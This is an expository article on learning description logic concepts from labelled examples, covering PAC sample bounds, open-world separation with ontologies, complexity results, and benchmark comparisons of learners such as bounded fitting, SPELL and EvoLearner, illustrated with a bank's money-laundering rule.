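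The condition "some chain has Personal accounts at positions 1 and 2" is false of the example for {1,2}, because each of its chains lacks a Personal account at one of those positions. The condition is true of every other example. The example for {1,3}, for instance, has a chain that lacks a Personal account only at position 3. If the sample doesn't include the example for {1,2}, every sampled example satisfies the condition, so the most specific fit includes it and wrongly rejects the example for {1,2} when that example appears later.

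The same happens with every example missing from the sample. With chains of 20 payments and sets of ten positions, there are 184,756 equally likely examples. A learner that has seen 1,000 of them is wrong about all the others, even though the target concept is a single name.

A most general fit has the opposite fault, since it excludes only what the negative examples rule out. Suppose the target is "has a chain of two payments to accounts that each have both labels A and B". There are four weaker patterns with one label at each step: AA, AB, BA and BB. For each pattern, Ten Cate and colleagues build a negative example that satisfies every EL concept that does not imply the pattern. If a learner sees only the negative examples for AA and AB, the most general fit is "has an AA chain and an AB chain". This concept does not imply BA, so it is true of the negative example for BA, which it should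 reject. A chain of n payments has 2ⁿ patterns, and the learner has to see the negative example for each one.

Funk and colleagues extend both results from EL to almost all the fragments covered by their result on shallow fits. The two exceptions are the fragment with only "some" and "or", where a learner that returns most specific fits can be sample-efficient, and the fragment with only "all" and "and", where a learner that returns most general fits can be.

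In these two cases, bounded fitting itself returns the kind of fit in question. A concept made from "some" and "or" is really a list of paths, such as "pays a criminal, or pays someone who pays a business". If every path ends in a concept name, one list is more specific than another only when it leaves out some of the paths. The shortest fit has no path to spare, so it is also a most specific one. (This would not hold if paths could end in ⊤. Then ∃pays.⊤ might be the shortest fit even though the more specific ∃pays.∃pays.⊤ also fits.)

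### Two refinement operators

Most practical learners use refinement, and whether they generalise well can depend on small details. Ten Cate and colleagues compare two refinement operators for EL. Both replace a concept of size k with more specific concepts of size at most 2k + 1. The operator ρ₁ returns all of these, while ρ₂ returns only those with no other concept between them and the original.

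They combine each operator with the same simple search. It starts from ⊤, refines all its candidates in every round, keeps those true of all the positive examples, and stops as soon as one fits. If several fit, it returns the shortest.

The search with ρ₁ is sample-efficient, unlike the search with ρ₂. With ρ₁, the size limit is 3 in the first round, 7 in the second and 15 in the third, much as in a bounded fitting search that doubles its limit. This makes the search an Occam algorithm. With ρ₂, the search moves down through the concepts in the smallest possible steps, so it reaches general concepts before specific ones. It therefore returns a most general fit whenever there is one, so the negative result for such fits applies.

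Ten Cate and colleagues do not extend this conclusion to working systems, whose scoring rules and shortcuts are harder to analyse. For example, DL-Learner's length penalty favours short concepts without limiting their size.

### Why no fast learner is likely to have the guarantee

Bounded fitting needs few examples but may take a long time to run, because finding a short fit is NP-complete. Funk and colleagues show that an efficient PAC learner, which would be sample-efficient and run in polynomial time, is unlikely to exist for ALC or its fragments. They use separate arguments for languages that have both "and" and "or" and for languages that lack at least one of them.

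If a fragment has "some" or "all" but lacks "and" or "or", it probably has no efficient PAC learner, because such a learner could be used to decide whether any concept fits a set of labelled examples, which is NP-hard in these fragments. Given N examples, a program could make them all equally likely and run the learner with the allowed error set below 1/N. A mistake on even one example would mean an error of at least 1/N, so a successful learner has to return a perfect fit. The program then checks the result, and if it doesn't fit, there is probably no fitting concept. This would give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP, so NP would equal RP, the class of problems for which such methods exist, which most researchers think is false.

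The argument does not work for full ALC, because deciding whether a fit exists there takes only polynomial time. But ALC can express every formula built from concept names with "and" and "or", such as Business ⊓ (Personal ⊔ Criminal). Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant had shown that an efficient PAC learner for such formulas could be used to break RSA encryption in polynomial time.

This limits the polynomial-time algorithm in the 2026 paper, which computes a concept that fits as many training examples as any concept in the language can. Funk and colleagues point out that if the algorithm were also sample-efficient, it would be an efficient PAC learner. So it almost certainly isn't sample-efficient, despite its optimal fit.

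### Counting and numeric features

Numbers can undermine the guarantee by making too many short concepts available, since even a very large number adds no nodes to a concept.

When concepts can include counting, the 2026 system limits the numbers at stage k to g(k). Funk and colleagues prove that the search is then an Occam algorithm if g grows at least in proportion to k and at most as fast as 2 to the power of some polynomial in k. The upper limit can be this high because there are roughly (|Σ| + g(k))ᵏ concepts to consider, and only the logarithm of that number matters.

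Suppose g(k) = 2ᵏ in the running example. At size 10, concepts may then contain any number up to 1,024, which raises the number of node labels from 10 to about 2,060. The counting bound only about triples, from 262 examples to about 793.

Numeric features are harder. Funk and colleagues prove that bounded fitting loses the guarantee if every numeric threshold in the data gets its own concept name.

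Suppose, for example, that three accounts make payments, and the database records each payment as an object with a numeric feature called amount.

| Account | Amounts of its payments |
|---|---|
| x | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| y | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| z | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

The concept "made a payment of exactly 5" is true of x and z only. "Exactly 3" picks out x and y, "exactly 4" picks out z alone, and "exactly 8" picks out nobody. Every one of the eight possible sets of accounts has its own amount. In the logic, the concept for 5 is

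∃makes.((amount ≤ 5) ⊓ (amount ≥ 5)),

which has four nodes. So a concept of size 4 fits any labelling of the three accounts, even a random one.

The same trick works for any number of accounts, if they make enough payments. A short concept then fits the sample by using a number that happens to identify the positive examples in it, but misses those outside it. The concept looks simple only because its measured size doesn't include the information in the number.

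The trick works only with both many different values and objects that have many successors. With 20 accounts, each would have to make more than 500,000 payments. Funk and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds again if either the number of different values or the number of successors per object has a fixed limit. For example, days of the week and employees' ages take few values, and people have few children or spouses. Payment data may have neither limit, because amounts vary widely and a large company's account can make very many payments.

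Counting the digits of a number towards the size of the concept would also keep the guarantee. Funk and colleagues prefer not to, because a condition on salary should not count as more complex just because the salary is higher.

### Can examples single out one concept?

PAC learning allows a small error, so the learned concept may differ from the target. A stricter aim is to find a finite characterisation, a finite set of examples that only the target concept fits, counting equivalent concepts as one. Ten Cate, Koudijs and Ozaki (2024), in *On the Power and Limitations of Examples for Description Logic Concepts*, work out for which description logics every concept has one.

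One paper opens with the example of an e-bike, defined as Bicycle ⊓ ∃Contains.Battery. In a small database of vehicles, one positive and two negative examples are enough to rule out every other EL concept. In ALC, the concept "a bicycle that does not contain a basket" also fits these three examples.

The same is true of the bank's examples. In EL, anything true of both a1 and a2 must follow from what they have in common, which is a chain of two payments ending at a criminal. That leaves only four concepts that differ in meaning: ⊤, ∃pays.⊤, ∃pays.∃pays.⊤ and ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal. The negative example a4 satisfies all but the last. So if the concept is in EL, three of the investigators' four examples are enough to identify it as ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal.

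In ALC no finite set of examples can do this. Consider the concept of an account that pays some account that pays a criminal, or whose longest outgoing chain of payments has exactly 1,000 steps. A chain of 1,000 steps visits 1,001 accounts, so in a database with fewer accounts it must visit some account twice. It then contains a loop and can continue forever. The second condition is therefore false of every account in such a database, and the whole concept fits the same examples as ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal. The two concepts disagree only in larger databases. Adding larger examples doesn't help, because we can replace 1,000 with a larger number.

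The table shows how much depends on the choice of constructors. All the languages in it include "and" and "some".

| Other constructors | Does every concept have a finite characterisation? | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| inverse roles, ⊤, ⊥ | yes | polynomial time |
| inverse roles, ⊤, ⊥, "or" | yes | can need exponentially large sets |
| "all", "or" | yes | can need sets larger than any fixed tower of exponentials |
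| "all", counting, ⊤ | yes | no polynomial-time method unless P = NP |
| "all", ⊥ | no | |
| "all", inverse roles | no | |
| counting, "or" | no | |

Whether a set of examples singles out one concept also depends on the vocabulary. Ten Cate and colleagues give two examples that single out ∃R.A in a language with "and", "some" and "or", as long as A is the only concept name. If someone adds a name B that is true of nothing in the database, ∃R.(A ⊔ B) also fits the examples. If a bank introduces a new account label, its old examples could therefore no longer single out one rule.

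Finite characterisations matter for learners that choose their own questions. Such a learner makes up a case, asks an expert whether the target is true of it, and repeats this until only one concept is left. This works only if a finite number of answers is enough, which rules out ALC. EL concepts can be learned this way in polynomial time, even with inverse roles, whereas they probably cannot be learned efficiently from random examples. A bank that can ask its investigators about invented accounts may therefore learn a rule with much less computation than one that has only a file of past decisions.

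### When the guarantee applies

The PAC guarantee covers only new cases from the same distribution as the examples. If the investigators examine only active accounts, their sample will contain no accounts without payments. The concept with "all" could then make no errors on active accounts and still be wrong about every inactive one. The distribution can also change after training. Launderers who learn of the rule can add a third account between themselves and the criminal, and then the accounts the bank most wants to find will no longer resemble those in the sample.

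Error is also an average over all accounts, which makes it a poor measure when positive cases are rare. If one account in 1,000 is suspicious, a random sample of 101 accounts contains no suspicious ones about 90% of the time. Bounded fitting may then return ⊥, which fits such a sample, has size 1 and is wrong about only 0.1% of accounts. This meets the 10% error target, but ⊥ never finds a suspicious account. To be sure of missing no more than a tenth of them, the bank would need ε = 0.0001, which raises the bound for concepts up to size 3 to about 100,000 examples. The bank could add more suspicious accounts to the sample, but the guarantee would then apply to that mixture and not to its customers as a whole.

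The PAC definition also assumes that some concept in the language gives the correct labels. If none does, a short concept that fits enough random examples still has a small error, because the counting argument only requires the labels to follow some fixed rule. But no short concept may fit the examples, or no concept at all, as with a1 and a5 in ALC. Wrong labels have a similar effect. The 2023 paper by ten Cate and colleagues leaves both cases to future work.

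There is a weaker bound for concepts that fit most of the examples but not all. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, the error of every concept in H exceeds its share of mistakes on the examples by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this requires 501 examples for concepts up to size 3 and 1,307 for size 10, about five times as many as when the concept fits every example. With 1,307 random examples, a concept of size 10 that gets 6% of them wrong will, with 95% probability, get at most 16% of new cases wrong. If the labels contain mistakes, the 16% limit applies to disagreement with labels of the same quality, not with the truth.

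## What changes when the data are incomplete and an ontology is added?

Because the bank's database contains no payments by b2, b2 has so far counted as paying nobody. But b2 may move money through another bank, whose records the investigators can't see. The open world assumption allows for this by treating missing facts as unknown. It is the usual assumption when data come with an ontology, and it changes which concepts fit the examples.

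### Truth in every model

A database and an ontology together form a knowledge base. A model of the knowledge base is one way the world could be if every recorded fact and every statement in the ontology is true. It may also contain facts and objects that the database does not record. The knowledge base entails that an account satisfies a concept if the account satisfies it in every model.

Suppose for now that the ontology is empty. The table compares the two assumptions on the ten accounts.

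| Concept | True under the closed world assumption | Entailed under the open world assumption |
|---|---|---|
| ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal | a1, a2 | a1, a2 |
| ∀pays.∃pays.Criminal | a1, a2, b2, c1, d | none |
| ∀pays.Business | a1, a3, a4, b2, c1, d | none |
| ¬Business | a1, a2, a3, a4, p1, c1, d | none |

The concept with "some" still covers its two accounts, because additional facts cannot undo the payments from a1 to b1 and from b1 to c1. The concepts with "all" no longer cover any accounts. For example, in some model a1 also pays an electricity company that pays no criminal, so ∀pays.∃pays.Criminal is false of a1. Only the ontology can exclude such a model, for instance by stating that accounts of a certain kind pay only businesses. Negated concepts have the same problem, since any account without a label might be a business.

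This settles the tie between the two shortest concepts that fit the investigators' examples. The concept ∀pays.∃pays.Criminal no longer fits, because the knowledge base does not entail it for the positive examples a1 and a2. The only shortest concept that fits is now ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal.

Upper limits on counts also stop working. Account a5 pays two businesses and a1 pays one, so under the closed world assumption (≤ 1 pays.⊤) accepted a1 and rejected a5. Under the open world assumption, a1 may have a second payee that the bank has not recorded, so the concept no longer accepts a1. If the investigators swap the labels, (≥ 2 pays.⊤) separates the two accounts, provided that different names stand for different accounts.

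### Weak and strong separation

For a concept to fit, the knowledge base must now entail that every positive example satisfies it, but there are two reasonable requirements for the negative examples. Weak separation requires that, for each negative example, the knowledge base does not entail that the example satisfies the concept, while strong separation requires it to entail that the example does not satisfy the concept.

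∃pays.∃pays.Criminal separates the four examples weakly but not strongly. The bank cannot rule out that a3 or a4 satisfies the concept, because b2 may pay a criminal and d may be one.

Databases record only positive facts, so strong separation needs an ontology that can exclude something. Suppose the bank has cleared a3 and a4 after an audit, and its ontology contains two statements:

Cleared ⊑ ∀pays.Vetted, "cleared accounts pay only vetted accounts"

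Vetted ⊑ ∀pays.¬Criminal, "vetted accounts pay no criminals"

The knowledge base now entails that a3 and a4 do not pay anyone who pays a criminal, so ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal separates the examples strongly. The shorter concept ¬Cleared does too, but it only repeats the outcome of the audit. The knowledge base entails ¬Cleared for a1 because a1 pays b1, which pays a criminal and so cannot be vetted.

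Each kind of separation has a characteristic fault, which Jung and colleagues illustrate with small examples. Weak separation can depend on gaps in the data. Suppose a database records that Anna is a person and a citizen of one country, and that Ben is a citizen of another, but not that Ben is a person. The concept Person then weakly separates Anna from Ben, but only because an entry is missing. An ontology in which every citizen is a person removes this false solution. Strong separation can fail where a difference seems obvious. If Anna votes for a left-wing party and Ben for a right-wing one, "votes for a left-wing party" does not strongly separate them until the ontology rules out voting for both.

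A strongly separating concept still separates the examples however many facts are added, as long as the knowledge base stays consistent, because adding a fact never cancels an entailment. A weakly separating concept can stop separating them after a single addition, as ∃pays.∃pays.Criminal would if the bank labelled d as Criminal.

### Helper names and queries

A separating concept may use a name that appears in neither the data nor the ontology. This sounds pointless, but it lets ALC separate examples that it otherwise could not. ALC cannot express "pays an account that pays it back" directly. With a new concept name A, consider

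¬A ⊔ ∃pays.∃pays.A.

If an account x pays y and y pays x, the concept is true of x in every model. Where x is not A, the first half of the concept is true of it. Where x is A, it pays an account that pays an A, namely x itself, so the second half is true. The knowledge base therefore entails the concept for x. If none of an account's payees pays it back, there is a model in which that account is the only A, and the concept is false of it. With an empty ontology, the concept is therefore entailed for exactly the accounts that are paid back by at least one payee.

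Jung and colleagues use a new name in the same way to express "was born in the country they are a citizen of". They prove that if new names help at all in ALCI (ALC with inverse roles), one is always enough. An existing name can often be used instead if the ontology places few constraints on it. In strong separation, new names never help, because any existing name would work equally well.

A person would have trouble reading such a concept, because A has no meaning to look up and the formula works only because it has to hold for every possible meaning of A. Evaluating it on the database in the ordinary way would also give the wrong result, since no account has the label A and ¬A is therefore true of all of them.

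The device works so well because of a link between separation and database queries. The query for a1 consists of all the facts connected to it, directly or through other accounts, with the names replaced by variables. It reads "x pays a business that pays a criminal, whom a personal account also pays, and someone pays that personal account". The combined query joins the queries for all the positive examples with "or". Some ALCI concept, possibly with a helper name, weakly separates the positive examples from a given negative one exactly when the knowledge base does not entail that the negative example satisfies the combined query.

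One direction of the proof is short. Suppose that in every model the negative example b satisfies the query of some positive example. Given any model, let a be a positive example whose query b satisfies. Then some objects around b match all the facts around a. Let the name a refer to the same object as b, and let the names around a refer to the matching objects. The result is still a model, since the ontology mentions no individual names. (This assumes that two names may refer to one object, which makes no difference for ALCI.) So any formula that the knowledge base entails for a is true of b in the original model. Since this holds for every model, any formula entailed for all the positive examples is also entailed for b.

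The argument applies to all of first-order logic, which therefore separates no more examples than ALCI with a helper name. Under the closed world assumption, first-order logic can separate far more. The combined query is a separating formula whenever one exists, and it is not much longer than the data. But it restates the data around each positive example, and Jung and colleagues call it "not very illuminating".

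Strong separation depends on whether a positive and a negative example could be the same object. To test a1 and a3, we make a second copy of the database, merge a1 in the first copy with a3 in the second, and check whether the result contradicts the ontology. Here it contradicts the bank's two statements, because the merged account is cleared and also pays b1, which pays a criminal. A strongly separating concept exists exactly when every pair of a positive and a negative example produces such a contradiction.

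### What it costs to decide

With complete data and no ontology, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a fitting ALC concept exists. The open world assumption makes this harder even with an empty ontology, where weak separability in ALCI is coNP-complete. A "no" answer then has a certificate that a program can check quickly, which is a match between the facts around a positive example and those around the negative one.

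Adding an ontology increases the computation required much further. The table gives the results for several pairs of languages, with helper names allowed in the ALC and ALCI rows. The last column applies when the ontology is fixed and only the database and the examples vary, as at a bank that writes its ontology once and records new payments every day.

| Ontology | Concepts | Separation | Everything varies | Only the data vary |
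|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCI | ALCI | weak | NExpTime-complete | NExpTime-complete |
| ALC | ALC | weak | NExpTime-complete | PSpace-complete |
| ALC or ALCI | the same | strong | ExpTime-complete | coNP-complete |
| EL | EL | weak | ExpTime-complete | ExpTime-complete |
| ELI | ELI | weak | undecidable | |
| ALC | EL or ELI | weak | undecidable | |

NExpTime is the exponential counterpart of NP, in which "yes" answers have certificates that can be exponentially long. For weak separability, the certificate describes a model in which the negative example does not satisfy the combined query. Strong separability is easier to decide because it only requires checking for contradictions, which reasoning programs do routinely. PSpace contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

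In the last column, the ALCI and ALC entries for weak separation correct an earlier result. *Learning Description Logic Concepts* had placed both problems only one level above NP when the ontology is fixed. A year later, four of its five authors found the mistake and proved the higher complexities shown here. For ALCI, the data alone can make the problem as hard as it is when the ontology also varies, so fixing a small ontology does not limit the difficulty as the earlier result suggested. Jung and colleagues also show that forbidding helper names does not make the ALCI problem easier.

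Surprisingly, adding counting to a language can make weak separability easier to decide. The problem is only ExpTime-complete for ALCQI, which extends ALCI with counting. The hardness proof for ALCI relies on folding a query so that several of its variables map to the same object, and a language that can count successors rules out most such folds.

The vocabulary can also be restricted. *Separating Positive and Negative Data Examples by Concepts and Formulas* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2020) shows that both weak and strong separation in ALCI remain decidable under this restriction.

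No program can decide whether a separating ELI concept exists, even though ELI (EL with inverse roles) is a much smaller language than ALCI. Because ELI has no "or", one description has to capture what all the positive examples share. An ontology can imply infinitely many further objects around each example, and with inverse roles, comparing these infinite structures is as hard as deciding whether a set of tiles can cover a rectangle of some size. The proof needs only two positive examples. A variation of it also disproved a 2018 claim that a related problem, learning database queries under an ELI ontology, was decidable.

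For these languages, no learner can both stop on every input and find a separating concept whenever one exists. Bounded fitting finds a separating concept if there is one but otherwise searches forever, and no test can reliably detect that none exists. Ten Cate and colleagues note that the method still works for ELI, because whether a separating concept of a given size exists is decidable, though ExpTime-complete. The PAC guarantee still holds, since it only concerns cases where a target concept exists.

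### Compiling an EL ontology into the data

EL is easier to handle because it has neither "not" nor "all". A program can add the ontology's consequences to the database and then forget the ontology. Suppose the bank's ontology says:

∃pays.Criminal ⊑ Flagged, "any account that pays a criminal is flagged"

Business ⊑ ∃ownedBy.Person, "every business has an owner who is a person"

The first statement adds the facts Flagged(b1) and Flagged(p1). The second implies that b1, b2 and b3 have owners, whom the database does not name. The program creates one new object o, labels it Person and makes it the owner of all three businesses. The real owners may be different people, but no EL concept can distinguish that case from a shared owner, because EL can follow the ownership relation only from a business to its owner, not from the owner back to other businesses.

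The enlarged database has eighteen facts. An EL concept is true of an account in this database exactly when the knowledge base entails the concept for that account, so weak separation becomes ordinary fitting on complete data. The compilation takes polynomial time, and it also works if the ontology contains axioms that make one role a special case of another or that give a certain label to everything at the receiving end of a role.

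This method fails with inverse roles. The concept ∃ownedBy.∃ownedBy⁻.Flagged, "has an owner who also owns a flagged account", is true of b2 in the enlarged database because b2 and b1 share the owner o, but the knowledge base doesn't entail that b2 satisfies it. Giving each business its own owner would help here, but an ontology can require endless chains of new objects, and for ELI there may be no finite database with the right properties.

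On the enlarged database, the shortest concept that fits the investigators' examples is ∃pays.Flagged, "pays a flagged account". It has size 2, down from 3, and is more general, since an account may be flagged for other reasons. But part of the complexity has moved into the ontology, which anyone checking the concept now has to read too.

An ontology can also make up for EL's lack of an "or". In an example from *Learning Description Logic Concepts*, the positive examples are an author of a paper at an AI conference and an author of an article in an AI journal, and the negative example is the author of a graphic novel. No EL concept separates the positive examples from the negative one on the data alone. If the ontology includes the rule that authors of either kind of AI publication are AI researchers, the single concept name AIResearcher separates them.

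After compilation, deciding whether an EL concept of at most a given size fits the examples is NP-complete, as it is without an ontology. Without the size limit, the problem is ExpTime-complete, and the known upper bound on the size of the smallest fitting concept is doubly exponential.

### SPELL with an ontology

SPELL reads an OWL file containing the ontology and the examples, compiles the ontology into the data, and then runs its usual search with a SAT solver. It returns the result as a query in SPARQL, the standard query language for web data.

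ELTL, the refinement learner in ten Cate and colleagues' comparison, does not compile the ontology. Its operator is designed for ontologies that contain only statements of the form A ⊑ B, where A and B are names. EL without an ontology has a refinement operator that is both finite and complete, but general EL ontologies do not, so it is unclear whether ELTL always finds a fitting concept when one exists.

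The two main experiments differ in how detailed their ontologies are. The YAGO ontology is essentially a hierarchy of names, and SPELL was about 30 times faster than ELTL on it. The other experiment used university problems from the OWL2Bench benchmark, whose ontology has 142 concept names, 83 role names and 173 statements between concepts. The databases contained about 2,500 objects, with 100 to 200 labelled examples, and each target concept contained only three to five names. SPELL solved each problem in under a second, while ELTL took 28, 152, 274 and 580 seconds on four of them and over an hour on the other two.

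SPELL was at least 28 times faster than ELTL on every problem, and more than 3,600 times faster on two. This is consistent with the idea that compiling a rich ontology speeds up learning, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of compiling from that of using a SAT solver. ELTL also crashed on these problems until the researchers switched off one of its options, which may have affected its times.

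The researchers built these problems themselves so that a fitting EL concept always existed, because one almost never exists for the existing benchmarks, which were designed for richer languages. SPELL's speed is therefore useful only when EL can express the target concept.

### Fitting a whole ontology

Everything above takes the ontology as given. In *Fitting Description Logic Ontologies to ABox and Query Examples*, Funk, Grosser and Lutz (2025) ask when an ontology can be fitted to examples. Each example is a small database with a yes-or-no query. The query must follow from the database and the ontology together in every positive example, and in no negative example.

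| Example | Database | Query |
|---|---|---|
| positive | x pays y, y is Criminal | is x Flagged? |
| positive | x pays y, y is Flagged | is x Suspicious? |
| negative | u pays v, v pays w | is u Suspicious? |

The ontology consisting of ∃pays.Criminal ⊑ Flagged and ∃pays.Flagged ⊑ Suspicious fits these examples. Without the negative example, the contradictory ontology ⊤ ⊑ ⊥ would fit too, because everything follows from a contradiction.

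To decide whether any ALC ontology fits, Funk and colleagues treat the positive examples as rules and apply them to the databases of the negative ones. Wherever a positive example's database matches, they add the label from that example's query. An ontology fits exactly when this process never adds a label that a negative example forbids. In the table, neither rule matches the negative example, because none of u, v and w has a label. If w were Criminal, the first rule would make v Flagged, the second would make u Suspicious, and no ontology would fit.

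The test gives the same answer for ALC and ALCI, and it sometimes finds that an ontology exists where one might not expect it. Suppose the positive example is "x pays itself; is x Flagged?" and the negative one is "u pays v; is u Flagged?". ALC cannot describe an account that pays itself, but the rule doesn't match the negative example, so there must be a fitting ontology. A new name M provides one:

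M ⊓ ∃pays.M ⊑ Flagged

¬M ⊓ ∃pays.¬M ⊑ Flagged

An account that pays itself is flagged whether or not it belongs to M, because it is one of its own payees and so matches at least one of them on M. In the negative example, u can belong to M while v does not. This is the same helper-name device as before, used inside the ontology.

When every query tests for a single label, as in these examples, the problem is coNP-complete. This is easier than using the resulting ontology, since working out what an ALC ontology entails is ExpTime-complete. The problem becomes much harder if queries can test whether some unnamed object exists. It is then complete for 2ExpTime, the class of problems solvable in doubly exponential time. With such queries, a positive example like "x is Criminal; does x pay some criminal?" acts as a rule that creates a new criminal, to whom the rule applies again, without end.

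Smaller ontology languages reduce the computational complexity. Grosser and Lutz show that for EL and ELI ontologies, the version with single labels can be solved in polynomial time. With unnamed objects in the queries, the problem is one level above NP for EL and ExpTime-complete for ELI.

*Fitting Ontologies and Constraints to Relational Structures* takes whole databases as examples and reads them under the closed world assumption. The ontology must be true in the positive databases and false in the negative ones. For EL, there is always a finite ontology that is true in all the positive databases and implies every other EL statement that is true in them. This ontology fits the examples if any EL ontology does, because it implies every statement in a fitting ontology and so is false wherever that ontology is false. However, even the smallest fitting EL ontology can be doubly exponential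 in the size of the examples, or singly exponential if the program stores repeated parts only once.

Funk and colleagues see the method as a way to produce small pieces that an engineer can add to an ontology one at a time. They do not expect anyone to use it to build the ontology for an entire field in one step.

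## How accurate and how short are learned concepts on real data?

The PAC guarantee covers cases where a reasonably short concept gives the correct labels. On real data there may be no such concept, so researchers also test learners on examples held back during training. They measure how often a learned concept labels these new examples correctly, and how long the concept is.

### The datasets and the scores

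Most of the published figures come from SML-Bench, a suite of nine learning tasks. To build it, Westphal, Bühmann and colleagues (*SML-Bench*, 2019) searched ten years of conference and journal papers for datasets that had relational structure and that other researchers could still obtain. The subjects include chemistry, medicine and Premier League football. One task, Carcinogenesis, is to predict which chemical compounds cause cancer. Its dataset contains 96,939 triples, which are statements linking two things, according to *Improving rule mining via embedding-based link prediction* (2024).

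Westphal and colleagues give a 23-node concept as an example of what a learner might return for this task. It describes compounds that contain none of four listed types of atom and also meet at least one of two conditions. The first is having at least three halide structures, not counting one type. The second is having a positive Ames test (a laboratory test for mutations) and at least five bonds that are not of type 7.

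The tests report accuracy and the F1-score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted objects that are positive, and recall is the share of positive objects that the concept accepts. In the bank example, ∃pays.Personal accepts only a2, so its precision is 1, its recall is 1/2 and its F1-score is 0.67. ⊤ accepts all four accounts, so its precision is 1/2 and its recall is 1, which also gives an F1-score of 0.67, although it classifies only two accounts correctly and ∃pays.Personal classifies three. Because a concept that accepts too many objects can still get a high F1-score, the score is hard to interpret without the F1-score of ⊤ on the same data.

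Funk and colleagues used ten-fold cross-validation in the 2026 paper. The program divides the examples into ten parts, learns from nine, tests the result on the tenth, and repeats until every part has been the test set once. Each learner had five minutes per run. It could use counting up to three and, where its software allowed, numeric features.

### Short concepts against very long ones

The table gives average F1-scores on the held-back examples, with the average size of the learned concepts in brackets. "Optimal fit" is the polynomial-time algorithm that correctly classifies as many training examples as any concept in the language can.

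| Dataset | ⊤ | Bounded fitting | EvoLearner | TDL | Optimal fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinogenesis | 0.71 | 0.73 (6) | 0.71 (5.5) | 0.62 (880) | 0.56 (4,716) |
| Hepatitis | 0.58 | 0.81 (5) | 0.77 (4.5) | 0.83 (1,437) | 0.53 (53,270) |
| Lymphography | 0.73 | 0.83 (10) | 0.84 (17.4) | 0.82 (112) | 0.74 (331) |
| Mammographic | 0.63 | 0.81 (9.1) | 0.78 (3.2) | 0.69 (5,781) | 0.76 (1,925) |
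| Mutagenesis | 0.50 | 0.90 (1) | 1.00 (3) | 0.78 (26.5) | 1.00 (1) |
| Nctrer | 0.74 | 1.00 (2) | 1.00 (2.4) | 1.00 (2) | 0.99 (64) |
| Premier League | 0.67 | 0.97 (2) | 1.00 (5) | 0.47 (298) | 1.00 (23) |
| Pyrimidine | 0.67 | 0.95 (5.9) | 0.91 (6.4) | 0.82 (15.9) | 0.90 (61) |

The concepts learned by bounded fitting never average more than ten nodes, and its score is always within 0.1 of the best in the row. Many of the gaps between its scores and EvoLearner's are too small to show which is better. On Pyrimidine, for instance, the two averages differ by 0.04, while the scores vary by more than 0.1 from fold to fold.

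The optimal fit overfits badly on several datasets. On Hepatitis, its concepts have over 53,000 nodes, and they have a lower F1-score on new patients than a concept that accepts everyone. In Lymphography, no two objects are bisimilar, so the algorithm classifies every training example correctly, but it gets only 73% of new cases right. Bounded fitting's ten-node concepts get 80% right.

The clearest win for a very long concept is on Hepatitis, where TDL scores 0.83 and bounded fitting scores 0.81. TDL's concepts there are nearly 300 times as long, and the two learners have the same accuracy, 84%. TDL was at a disadvantage throughout, because it supports yes-or-no features but not numeric ones, and because Funk and colleagues switched off its ability to name individual objects so that all the learners would use the same language. Its low scores on datasets such as Mammographic are therefore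 weak evidence against decision trees as a method.

Slightly longer concepts sometimes do better too. On Premier League, EvoLearner's five-node concepts classify every new case correctly, while bounded fitting's two-node concepts get 97% right. Bounded fitting probably stopped at size 2 because it had found a perfect fit to the training examples. If so, the shortest concept that fit those examples was the wrong one, as could also have happened with the bank's two concepts of size 3.

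Bounded fitting's score of 0.90 on Mutagenesis has a standard deviation of 0.32. Nine perfect folds and one score of zero would produce these figures, so the learner may have failed completely on one fold.

On Carcinogenesis, bounded fitting's F1-score is only 0.02 above that of ⊤, and Funk and colleagues remark that no learner does particularly well. Bounded fitting does better on accuracy, with 70% against 55% for ⊤, so its six-node concepts capture some pattern. EvoLearner's accuracy is 56%, which suggests that its concepts accept nearly everything.

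### The language can matter more than the learner

In the 2025 paper, Funk and colleagues ran a similar test, also with ten folds and five minutes, but limited every learner to plain ALC. The next table compares those accuracies with the 2026 ones. "Constant answer" is the accuracy of giving every object the more common label.

| Dataset | Constant answer | Bounded fitting, ALC | Bounded fitting, with counting and features | EvoLearner, ALC | EvoLearner, with counting and features |
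|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinogenesis | 55% | 55% | 70% | 53% | 56% |
| Hepatitis | 59% | 58% | 84% | 58% | 77% |
| Lymphography | 57% | 80% | 80% | 81% | 82% |
| Mammographic | 54% | 77% | 83% | 46% | 80% |
| Mutagenesis | 67% | 81% | 97% | 78% | 100% |
| Nctrer | 59% | 63% | 100% | 60% | 100% |

The computers and software versions also changed between the two papers, so differences of a few points may have other causes. But on Hepatitis and Nctrer, both learners improve from roughly the score of giving every example the same answer to a good or perfect score. The Hepatitis result is expected, since ALC can distinguish only nine groups of objects there.

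CELOE and SPaCEL generally had lower accuracy than the other two learners in the 2025 test. SPaCEL's concepts were also much longer, and Funk and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible explanation.

On Mutagenesis, a single-node concept classifies nearly every molecule correctly when numeric features are available, but without them no concept of up to eight nodes fits the training data perfectly. The single node must therefore be a comparison between a recorded number and a threshold. A number that separates the classes this well may nearly restate the label, in which case the perfect scores are weak evidence of learning from the structure of molecules.

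### How much accuracy does a shorter concept cost?

Varying how strongly a single learner prefers short concepts shows the effect of length more clearly than comparing different learners, which also differ in other ways. The documentation for dice-group's *EvoLearner* (2021) reports such a test on SML-Bench. EvoLearner scores each candidate by its quality and its length, and the researchers varied the weight on quality from 8,092 down to 32. The table gives the F1-scores for four of the nine weights, with average length in brackets.

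| Dataset | Weight 2,048 | Weight 512 | Weight 128 | Weight 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 0.79 (19.8) | 0.76 (11.2) | 0.70 (7.3) | 0.59 (5.4) |
| Carcinogenesis | 0.70 (23.4) | 0.67 (17.1) | 0.61 (5.4) | 0.60 (3.0) |
| Pyrimidine | 0.91 (11.4) | 0.92 (11.3) | 0.88 (10.9) | 0.78 (5.1) |
| Mammographic | 0.81 (20.4) | 0.80 (11.2) | 0.78 (3.0) | 0.78 (3.0) |
| Lymphography | 0.84 (17.1) | 0.83 (7.7) | 0.87 (3.1) | 0.87 (3.0) |

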